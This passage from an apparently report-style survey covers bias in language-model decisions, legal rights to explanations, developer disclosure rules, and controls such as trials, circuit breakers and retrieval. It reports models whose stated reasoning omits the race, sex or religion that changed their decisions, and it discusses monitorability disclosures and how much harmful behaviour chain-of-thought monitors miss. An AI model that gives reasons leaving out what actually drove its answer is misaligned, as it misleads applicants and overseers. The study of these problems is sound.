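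Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, were less successful with seven older models. They asked the models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, to give reasons for their answers, or both. None of these prompts reduced bias consistently. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Kondapally and colleagues used a prompt against dialect bias that helped in most cases, but the results varied from run to run.

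The studies used different models, tasks and instructions, which could explain much of the disagreement. Karvonen and Marks also showed that the same instruction can work in one prompt and fail in a longer one. A bank loses little by including an anti-bias instruction, but it should test the exact prompt it plans to use.

The results are more encouraging for summaries, the main task of the bank's model. Huijzer and Chen had the models summarise identical requests from people of different ages, sexes and backgrounds. They masked the words that revealed these characteristics, then asked the models to decide each request from its summary. They found little evidence of bias, apart from some differences by age for GPT-3.5 in English.

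### Bias that the reasoning leaves out

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that its decisions are biased. Karvonen and Marks examined only settings where the decisions were biased, searching the reasoning for keywords and having GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any justification that mentioned race or sex.

In one test setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10% to 11% more often. Changing only the name changed its decision for 63 résumés, and it did not acknowledge the candidate's race or sex in any of these cases.

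This agrees with the hint tests, in which models often failed to mention what had changed their answers. The problem may be especially bad in résumé screening, because a model can easily write a plausible justification for either decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated the search for hidden biases. One language model reads a few files and suggests characteristics that might affect the decision. It then helps create two versions of each file, one with the characteristic and one without, and the model under test makes a decision on each. If the approval rates differ significantly, another language model checks whether the tested model's reasoning cites the characteristic. The researchers counted a bias as hidden if the reasoning cited the characteristic in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

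One study tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loan decisions, using 2,500 artificial applications for the loans. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants, and its reasoning rarely cited religion. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and acceptable in the other. A loan officer who saw only one of these explanations would have had no reason to object.

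All the hidden sex biases favoured women, and all the hidden racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The hiring biases were mostly 3 to 5 points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, perhaps because the models always reasoned before deciding.

The automated search also found biases that a test of names would miss. Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written loan applications more often than informal ones, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. This preference could put some immigrants at a disadvantage even if the model slightly favours foreign names. Arcuschin and colleagues leave the user to judge whether such effects are unfair.

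### Editing the model's activations

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove information about race and sex from the model's activations. For race, the edit has four steps in each layer of the network:

1. Run the model on short artificial scenarios about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group. Call the two averages m₁ and m₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its usual spread so that highly variable activations don't dominate. Rescale the result to a length of 1. This is the direction u that separates the groups.
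3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(m₁·u + m₂·u).
4. Whenever the model processes a new token, move its activations h to the midpoint: h′ = h − (h·u − b)u.

The term h·u is the position of the activations along the direction. If the group averages are at 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, so a résumé at 2.8 and one at 0.9 both move to 2. The parts of the activations at right angles to the direction stay the same. The researchers did the same for sex and applied both edits to every token in every layer.

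The edit used directions learned from artificial scenarios, but it also reduced bias on real résumés, typically to below 1% and always to below 2.5%. It also worked when a candidate's college, rather than their name, suggested their race. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black.

To measure the cost, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

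| Model | MMLU before the edit | MMLU after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The smallest model lost 3.7 points, which could matter, but the others lost little. A simpler edit, which moved the activations to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

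This partly answers the objection that no one can remove an attribute for one use and keep it for another. The edit happens while the model runs, so a lender could switch it on for loan decisions and a hospital could leave it off for diagnoses. However, the experiment covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and all its realistic tests involved hiring. Like a probe, the edit needs access to activations, which suppliers don't normally provide.

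### Does a fix carry over to other uses?

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, tested whether a fix for bias in one use also works in others. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for advice with a numerical answer, such as how much to offer someone for a product, and varied the seller's name. The model suggested lower prices when the name was typical of Black Americans.

The researchers scored each neuron, a small unit of the network, by how much it contributed to the output. They then pruned the neurons that ranked high for Black names but not for white ones, setting their activations to zero. In the table, the gap is the average price difference in standard deviations. A negative number means lower prices for Black sellers.

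| Prompts used to choose the neurons | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None (no pruning) | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| Other products | −0.20 |
| Other topics, such as finance and leisure activities | −0.37 |

Pruning neurons chosen for that exact product almost eliminated the gap, but pruning neurons chosen from other topics removed only about 40% of it. The researchers found no "bias neuron" that was responsible everywhere.

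Ma and colleagues conclude that the law should place responsibility on deployers, who know how they will use a model, and not only on developers, who can't foresee every use. Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models* reports that Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, wants regulators to consider requiring deployers to carry out rigorous bias audits.

The experiment supports testing each use separately, but it is weaker evidence about who should be liable. It used one small model and one kind of repair, and the edit by Karvonen and Marks carried over better from artificial scenarios to real résumés. A deployer may also be unable to make the repair, since only the supplier can prune a rented model. Ma and colleagues accept that holding a supplier liable could be effective if the supplier had data on the deployer's use. They also discuss *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court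 accepted that a supplier of résumé-screening software could be liable for discrimination, as an employer would be.

### Over-correction

The same kind of clue about race can bias decisions in opposite directions. Names typical of Black Americans lowered the price Llama suggested but raised the chance of an interview in the hiring tests. A general instruction to be more generous to Black people would reduce the first bias and increase the second.

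Törnberg suspects that developers have over-corrected for the form of discrimination that is easiest to check. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 percentage points for Black names and 8 for Arab names. But most rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, and all rated writers of African American English as less hireable. An auditor who only swapped names on job applications might conclude that the models slightly favoured Black candidates and miss the much larger penalty for dialect.

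Gerszberg and colleagues found similarly mixed results for women. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them recommended paying her less. The pay gap across all industries was usually under 3 cents per dollar, but it reached 11 cents for one model in consulting. They, too, suggest that the models may be overcompensating when a question seems sensitive.

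Over-correction is plausible but unproven, because neither study compared the same models before and after the training that supposedly caused it. In the matched-résumé tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, every candidate applied for a software engineering job, so the preference for women might not extend to other jobs, such as nursing.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images that showed historical European and American soldiers and politicians as men and women of various races, although almost all the real ones had been white men. Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders could not tell how Gemini had produced these images because Google had disclosed too little about the system.

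### What would an unbiased answer be?

Tests that use matched résumés treat a model as fair if it makes the same decision about two people who differ only in race or sex. By this definition, a preference for Black candidates is as much a bias as a preference for white ones. Someone who considers the whole hiring process might disagree, and see a small preference for Black candidates as compensation for discrimination by human recruiters.

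Another definition compares the results for real groups of applicants. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) scored about 10,000 real applications after removing names and other personal details. They counted an applicant as selected if the score was at or above the median. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian applicants and 59.3% of Native American applicants, a ratio of 0.77. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. GPT-4o selected women and men at almost the same rate, 68.4% and 68.2%.

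GPT-4o never received the names, so swapping them could not have revealed the racial gap. The gap came from differences in the rest of the résumés, such as experience and education. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether those differences predict job performance, and on how much an employer should make up for unequal opportunities earlier in life.

Anzenberg and colleagues at Eightfold, which sells hiring software, report that the company's own task-specific model was more accurate than language models and gave more equal results, with a ratio of 0.96 between racial groups. They judged accuracy by whether employers had advanced or hired the candidate, so a model could appear accurate by copying the employers' prejudices. Still, an organisation that needs only a score has good reason to compare a language model with a model built for the job.

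Much of what a language model produces contains no decision to compare. If the bank asks for pictures of typical chief executives for a leaflet, the model could show women in half of them or as often as women run companies. Anthis and colleagues describe which of these to choose as an open question for image searches. A test can measure how often the pictures show women, but the bank has to decide what the share should be.

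## What does disclosure by developers and deployers achieve?

A bank can discover that its language model treats two groups of applicants differently and never tell anyone outside the bank. Disclosure is meant to let other people act on what a developer or deployer knows. A refused applicant can contest the decision, a bank can reject a supplier's model, and a regulator can order changes, but each needs different information.

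### Reasons for a refused applicant

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The current rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s Regulation B, requires them to state the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

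The official commentary, also from the CFPB, limits this duty. It sets no fixed number of reasons and allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It also accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. Suppose the bank's points table gives an applicant 20 points for credit history and 30 for debt. Applicants who barely passed averaged 25 and 45, so compared with them she lost more points on debt. All applicants averaged 45 and 40, so compared with them she lost more on credit history. With two inputs the bank would probably list both, but with twenty the method determines which reasons she sees.

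In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders that use AI not to rely on the agency's sample checklist of reasons if it omits the actual reason. The agency withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), in May 2025. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation, so it doesn't depend on either circular.

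### Two European rights to an explanation

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that EU data protection law contained no binding right to an explanation, but the EU's highest court has since found that it does. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer won a ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had not given "meaningful information about the logic involved", but it was unclear what the firm had to provide.

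According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. One suitable method is to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues recommended. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it.

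A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This lets someone outside the company compare the explanation with the formula.

The ruling covers automated decisions. According to Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, an earlier judgment held that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The right probably applies if a bank's loan officers almost always follow a score bought from an agency, but it may not if they treat the score as one consideration among many.

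Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would cover more of these mixed decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer to explain the role an AI system played in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and is based on the output of a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants and allocate public benefits.

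However, nobody can use this right in practice yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, but no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply, as the Commission explained in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) when the change was still a proposal.

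Even then, the Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A bank that keeps its old scoring model unchanged may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities, such as a city with a welfare model, must comply by August 2030 even if their systems don't change.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. This is realistic for an error in someone's data, but much less so for discrimination. An applicant might learn that two late payments led a bank to reject her application without learning that the bank approved other people with the same record.

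### An honest statement from a language model

US and EU law both require a lender to describe what it "actually" considered or applied when deciding on a loan. A lender that let a language model decide would struggle to comply, because the model would write a convincing reason on request, but models often leave out whatever changed their answer.

An honest statement would have to rest on experiments. Suppose the model refuses an applicant in 48 of 50 runs, but in only 5 of 50 once the bank deletes her two late payments from the file. The bank could truthfully tell her that an AI model had read her file and would probably have approved her without the late payments, but not that they were the only reason, because it hasn't tested anything else. If her file contains 20 facts, at 50 runs per test, deleting each fact in turn takes 1,000 runs, and deleting every pair takes another 9,500.

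The bank would also have to test factors unrelated to her finances. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two models approved formally written loan applications more often than informal ones. If such a model refused someone because of her writing style, the accurate reason would be "the wording of your letter". The bank would discover this only by rewriting the applicant's letter and running the model again. It would then have good grounds to stop using the model for this purpose, so the duty to give accurate reasons can be useful even if the bank never sends the explanation.

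A bank can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract figures from documents and basing the decision on a readable score. The bank can then give exact reasons for the decision.

### What a supplier tells the bank

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that a developer publishes with a trained model. A card describes the intended uses, the uses the developer advises against, the data, and the model's accuracy for different groups. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photos. Its card showed that when the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. A company with many older customers could use this to choose another model, or at least test this one further.

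Developers often leave the most useful information out of their disclosures. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Most cards described how the developer had trained the model, but few said much about its limitations or test results.

Developers of large language models publish longer documents called system cards, which cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. A card might include tests for stereotypes, deception and help with making weapons. The bank could learn from it that the model did well on a standard bias test, but not how often the model would omit a second loan from a summary. The developer can't report that because it has never seen the bank's files. So the card is more useful for deciding what to test than for showing that the model suits the bank.

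EU law entitles some companies to more information than a developer chooses to publish. The developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation on its capabilities and limitations to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. A bank that builds its own summarising tool on another company's model should therefore receive the documentation, but if it buys finished software, the documentation goes to the software company and the bank may not receive it.

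The Omnibus also makes it easier for a bank to investigate bias that its supplier hasn't reported. Deployers may now, in exceptional cases, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The law doesn't require them to look for bias in this way.

### What developers must disclose

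The EU's postponement did not affect most of its disclosure rules. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the duties for general-purpose models among those that kept their original dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the extra time allowed for older products.

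| Rule | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and label deepfakes and other AI-generated content | In force since 2 August 2026; developers of older generative systems had until 2 December to mark their output |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Document the model and publish a summary of its training data | In force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
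| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain individual decisions on request | No practical effect until 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Took effect in January 2026 |

Few of these disclosures would help a refused applicant. Under Article 50 she might learn that she is chatting with a machine, but not why it gave a particular answer. The EU's training-data summary lists the main sources of data, such as the most heavily used websites. A newspaper could use it to find out whether a developer had copied its articles, but a bank is unlikely to learn from it whether the training data included many payslips. The EU also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

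SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require developers to disclose information about bias or give reasons for individual decisions.

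### Scoring the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as whether they reveal the wages they pay for data labour. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues report an average score of 37 for the first edition, in October 2023. The average rose to 58 in 2024. For the latest edition, from December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) gives an average of 40, while Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives 41.

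The researchers changed the indicators in 2025, made several of them stricter, and added companies they had never scored before, so the 17-point fall doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. The earlier rise may also be exaggerated, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit information instead of only searching for it themselves.

The new companies don't account for the drops at individual firms, though. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The article concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release.

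A high score means that a company discloses a lot, but the information may still be unfavourable or wrong. The bank therefore can't use the index to determine which model is safest.

### A public audit and a posting requirement

Some of the best evidence that publicity can change a product comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three companies' software classified faces as male or female, using photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the researchers named the companies.

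Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and added two companies. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), gives these error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new, more accurate versions. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not included, had high error rates. This suggests that the improvement was due at least partly to publicity, not just to progress across the industry. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have done in the first audit. The named companies could also have concentrated on this particular kind of test. Even perfect accuracy would not settle whether anyone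 should use such software, for example in policing.

New York City tried to get employers to publish audits themselves through Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software every year, and they must post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, but the law doesn't require any particular result.

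Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers probably don't use such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from one that ignores the law. An employer with a poor result also has a reason to read the definition narrowly, because a published gap between racial groups could help someone sue for discrimination.

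The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### A decline that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 despite disclosing that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors. Davies and Bearman use this case to examine what developers disclose about monitorability and what those disclosures can achieve.

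One study scored 21 possible indicators on qualities such as how informative they are and how easily outsiders could verify them. It selected five and used them to assess system cards and other research published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three developers received the same marks.

| Indicator | What it would show | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw chains of thought and details of the model's architecture | Whether the model still needs written reasoning for complex tasks | Partial |
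| Naturalness | Whether people can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone | Full |

No developer reports all five indicators. Davies and Bearman add that each indicator has been reported by at least one developer, and they take this as a sign that reporting all five is feasible. However, they scored every report on the four indicators other than uplift as partial, so feasibility is well established only for uplift.

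Even the figures on uplift are hard to compare across developers. Suppose one developer's monitor catches 60% of harmful actions without the reasoning and 85% with it, an uplift of 25 points. If a rival reports 15 points, its model's chain of thought may be less informative, or it may have used test scenarios in which the actions alone revealed more. Davies and Bearman complain about the lack of standard tests, but their proposal leaves the choice of test to each developer. They want to leave room for better methods and make the results harder to game, but this means a bank or regulator still couldn't use the results to rank the models.

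Outsiders also have trouble verifying the results, because developers mostly use private tests. One exception is a pilot project in which several developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access to internal models and their raw chains of thought. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating their audit with similar access, through evaluators who work inside the companies or an independent verification organisation.

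OpenAI's disclosure attracted press coverage and led a US senator to press the company's chief executive about the model. But Davies and Bearman conclude from the release that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Their conclusion is reasonable, although we can't tell from one release whether the prospect of bad publicity will influence how OpenAI designs its next model.

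### Does disclosure make companies accountable?

A company is much more likely to face consequences for what it publishes when people can compare its results with those of other companies, outsiders can verify them, and someone has the power to act on them.

Raji and Buolamwini could offer the first two because they ran the same photos through every product. They had no authority over the companies, but customers could switch to another product, and the companies could fix the problem without giving up a product. OpenAI faced a harder choice with Astra, since acting on its own finding could have meant delaying or redesigning its most capable model. Publicity may therefore work best when fixing the problem requires little sacrifice.

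Local Law 144 provides a comparable measure, independent auditors, and a city agency that can impose fines, but it provides no way to know who should have published an audit. A public register of employers that use hiring software would make missing audits visible, and the agency could then investigate without waiting for complaints from candidates who may not know that software screened them.

Voluntary disclosure can also put candid developers at a disadvantage. A developer that measures monitorability and publishes a decline invites criticism, while a competitor that never runs the test has nothing to report. Requiring every developer to publish the same measures would reduce this disadvantage. Davies and Bearman make a related argument that each developer may hesitate to take on the burden of preserving monitorability unless it can see that its competitors are doing the same.

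A right to an explanation reaches fewer people, but it can have more force. In the Austrian customer's case, a court could demand to see Dun & Bradstreet's method and order a better explanation. For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office has had comparable powers since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 gives California less control over a release like Astra's. The state can penalise a developer for publishing a false account of catastrophic risk or for failing to follow its own safety framework, but a developer that accurately reports a decline in monitorability can still release the model if its framework allows it.

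## Which other controls are used when a model cannot be explained?

A developer can disclose everything it knows about a language model and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Hospitals and banks use such models anyway, so they need controls that work without an explanation. Sona, Sanjith and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond explainability* that such controls matter more than explanations for generative AI in public health. If a model invents case numbers in an outbreak report, knowing which words influenced it does not correct the report. Their article is an opinion piece without data, but other researchers have tested several of the controls it recommends.

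### Judging a model by its results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies moods. Alex John London (2019) uses these examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* to argue that medicine often accepts treatments it can't explain if there is good evidence that they work. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that patients could suffer if hospitals chose an explainable model over a more accurate one.

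Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also argue, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, that current explanation methods can't reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. They still consider explanations useful for developers or auditors looking for faults in a model as a whole.

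Sweden's MASAI trial is a good example of this kind of evidence. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without an AI model that scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists normally read every image, but in the AI group only one read those with low scores, which cut the number of readings by about 44%. The final results, from January 2026, compare the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the readers may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers did not need to explain any of the scores to show that AI-supported screening was no worse by the standard they had set.

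Trials can miss rare harms, though. If none of the n patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a harm that common would go unseen in 5% of such trials. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore can't rule out harm to 1 patient in 1,000. If a million people then used the system, harm at that rate would affect 1,000 of them.

Conditions can also differ from those in which the developer tested the model. Wong and colleagues (2021) examined a widely used commercial model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but at the University of Michigan's hospital the AUC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis there and produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. The developer's figures came from past records, not a randomised trial,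 but even a trial covers only certain hospitals over a certain period.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for language models because trial results for one version may not hold for the next. Aspirin contains the same compound as it did in 1950, but a supplier can replace a language model within months, and a hospital can rewrite the model's instructions in an afternoon.

Explanations can sometimes reveal a danger with less harm to people than a trial. In the pneumonia case, the researchers found the asthma pattern by reading a set of rules. A trial that used the neural network to decide which patients to send home might have exposed the pattern only after asthmatics had died.

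Some people in finance now want to define explainability by results. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June describe a workshop that defined it to include understanding both how decisions are made and whether a system behaves as intended. A bank could show that a system behaves as intended by testing its outcomes. This would make an explainability requirement easier to meet, but a refused applicant would still not get a reason for the decision.

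### Language models in clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first large studies of a language model in everyday care, on which OpenAI worked with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during a visit, but the clinician made every decision. The tool showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a possible concern, and red for a serious one that the clinician had to look at before continuing.

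The study compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits for mistakes.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% |

This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for about every 14. The effect on recovery is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI helped run the study, which tested its own model.

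How Penda introduced the tool seems to have mattered as much as the model. At first, clinicians who could see AI Consult's warnings ended about as many visits with an unresolved red warning as clinicians for whom it ran invisibly. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians using the tool and tracked how they responded to warnings. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, compared with about 40% in the other group.

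AI Consult checked a clinician's work, whereas the bank's model writes summaries that a person must check. If AI Consult missed a problem, the patient usually got the same care as she would have without it, although a false warning could still mislead the clinician. The bank could do the same by having loan officers write the summaries and the model look for omissions. This would save less time, but the model's oversights would do less damage.

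Randomised trials published in 2026 had mixed results. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, three language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or did not follow correct suggestions. The cases were imaginary, but the result shows that an organisation has to test a model together with the people who will use it.

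Xinge Tao and colleagues tested a chatbot with 2,069 real patients in China (*An LLM Chatbot to Facilitate Primary-to-Specialist Care Transitions*, 2026). The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 minutes without it. The main results were consultation times and ratings from patients and doctors, so they don't show whether anyone's health improved.

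A bank could run a similar trial by randomly choosing which loan files the model summarises and having a second officer review the decisions. It would learn within weeks whether officers overlook more debts when they use the summaries, but it would take years to learn whether more of the loans go unpaid.

### Limiting what the model does

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that firms may have to limit language models to low-risk activities because they don't know how developers trained the models. This control is simple, but it depends on someone classifying the risk correctly. A bank might class a model's summaries of loan files as low-risk because a loan officer makes the decision. If the officers stop opening the files and rely on the summaries, the model has much more influence than the bank assumed when it classified the risk.

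The OCC's November framework recommends judging risk by the possible consequences and by how much the system can do on its own, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By this standard, the bank should worry more about letting its model send letters than about switching to a larger model.

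For models that are hard to explain, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose several further safeguards. The developer should justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one in various scenarios. Suppose a neural network predicts defaults with an AUC of 0.82 and a points table achieves 0.81. The gain of 0.01 may not justify the loss of readability, especially if the network does worse on applications made during a recession. Even a clearly better model should fall no more than slightly short of the supervisor's explainability standards.

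The comparison works less well for language models, because a points table cannot draft a letter. The bank could still compare the model with standard letters that staff fill in by hand. If most customers need one of 12 standard letters, the language model may add little benefit while creating a risk of invented offers.

Another protection is repeatability testing, in which a firm or an outside tester checks whether a model's outputs stay consistent. The bank could have its model read the same 200 payslips ten times each and count how many get more than one answer. If 14 do, the model is unstable on 7% of them. The answers for the other 186 may still be wrong, because a model that always mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly income would pass this test.

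Automatic halts, or circuit breakers, stop a model in extreme or unexpected situations. The bank could suspend automatic letters if the number of customers disputing them doubled in a day. A halt limits how long the harm lasts but doesn't prevent the first bad letters, and someone must choose its threshold in advance. The bank also needs staff who can take over, and they are harder to find once it has cut the team that used to write the letters. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (July 2026) described plans to consider such halts for AI in financial markets, where many firms' systems could react to one another.

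Output floors are a more specialised safeguard. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and some are allowed to use their own models to calculate the risk of their loans. If a model underestimates risk, the bank may hold too little capital. The international Basel III rules therefore prevent the total from a bank's own models from falling below 72.5% of the total from a standard formula. If the formula gives £100 million of risk-weighted loans and the bank's model gives £50 million, the bank has to use £72.5 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest setting a stricter floor for complex AI models, or allowing them only for certain types of loan.

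A floor limits the damage from an undiscovered error, which few other safeguards can do. But it works only when the model's output is a number that can be compared with the result of a trusted formula, so there is no equivalent for a letter. It also protects the bank's depositors more than its applicants.

### Checking the answer automatically

Organisations can also build checks around the model. A common one is retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a language model with documents to answer from. Suppose a bank customer asks whether she can pause her repayments. The system has already divided the bank's policies into short passages and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts her question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the prompt. It then instructs the model to answer only from those passages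 and to cite them.

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, firms use retrieval to confine a model's output to a particular set of information. Retrieval makes the model more likely to stay within that set but does not guarantee it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval on 202 questions. Lexis+ AI gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% of the time and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. The tools have changed since, but the types of error are still instructive. Sometimes the system retrieved a passage that looked relevant but came from the wrong jurisdiction or had been overruled. Sometimes the model cited a real document that did not support its statement, which is hard to notice without opening the document.

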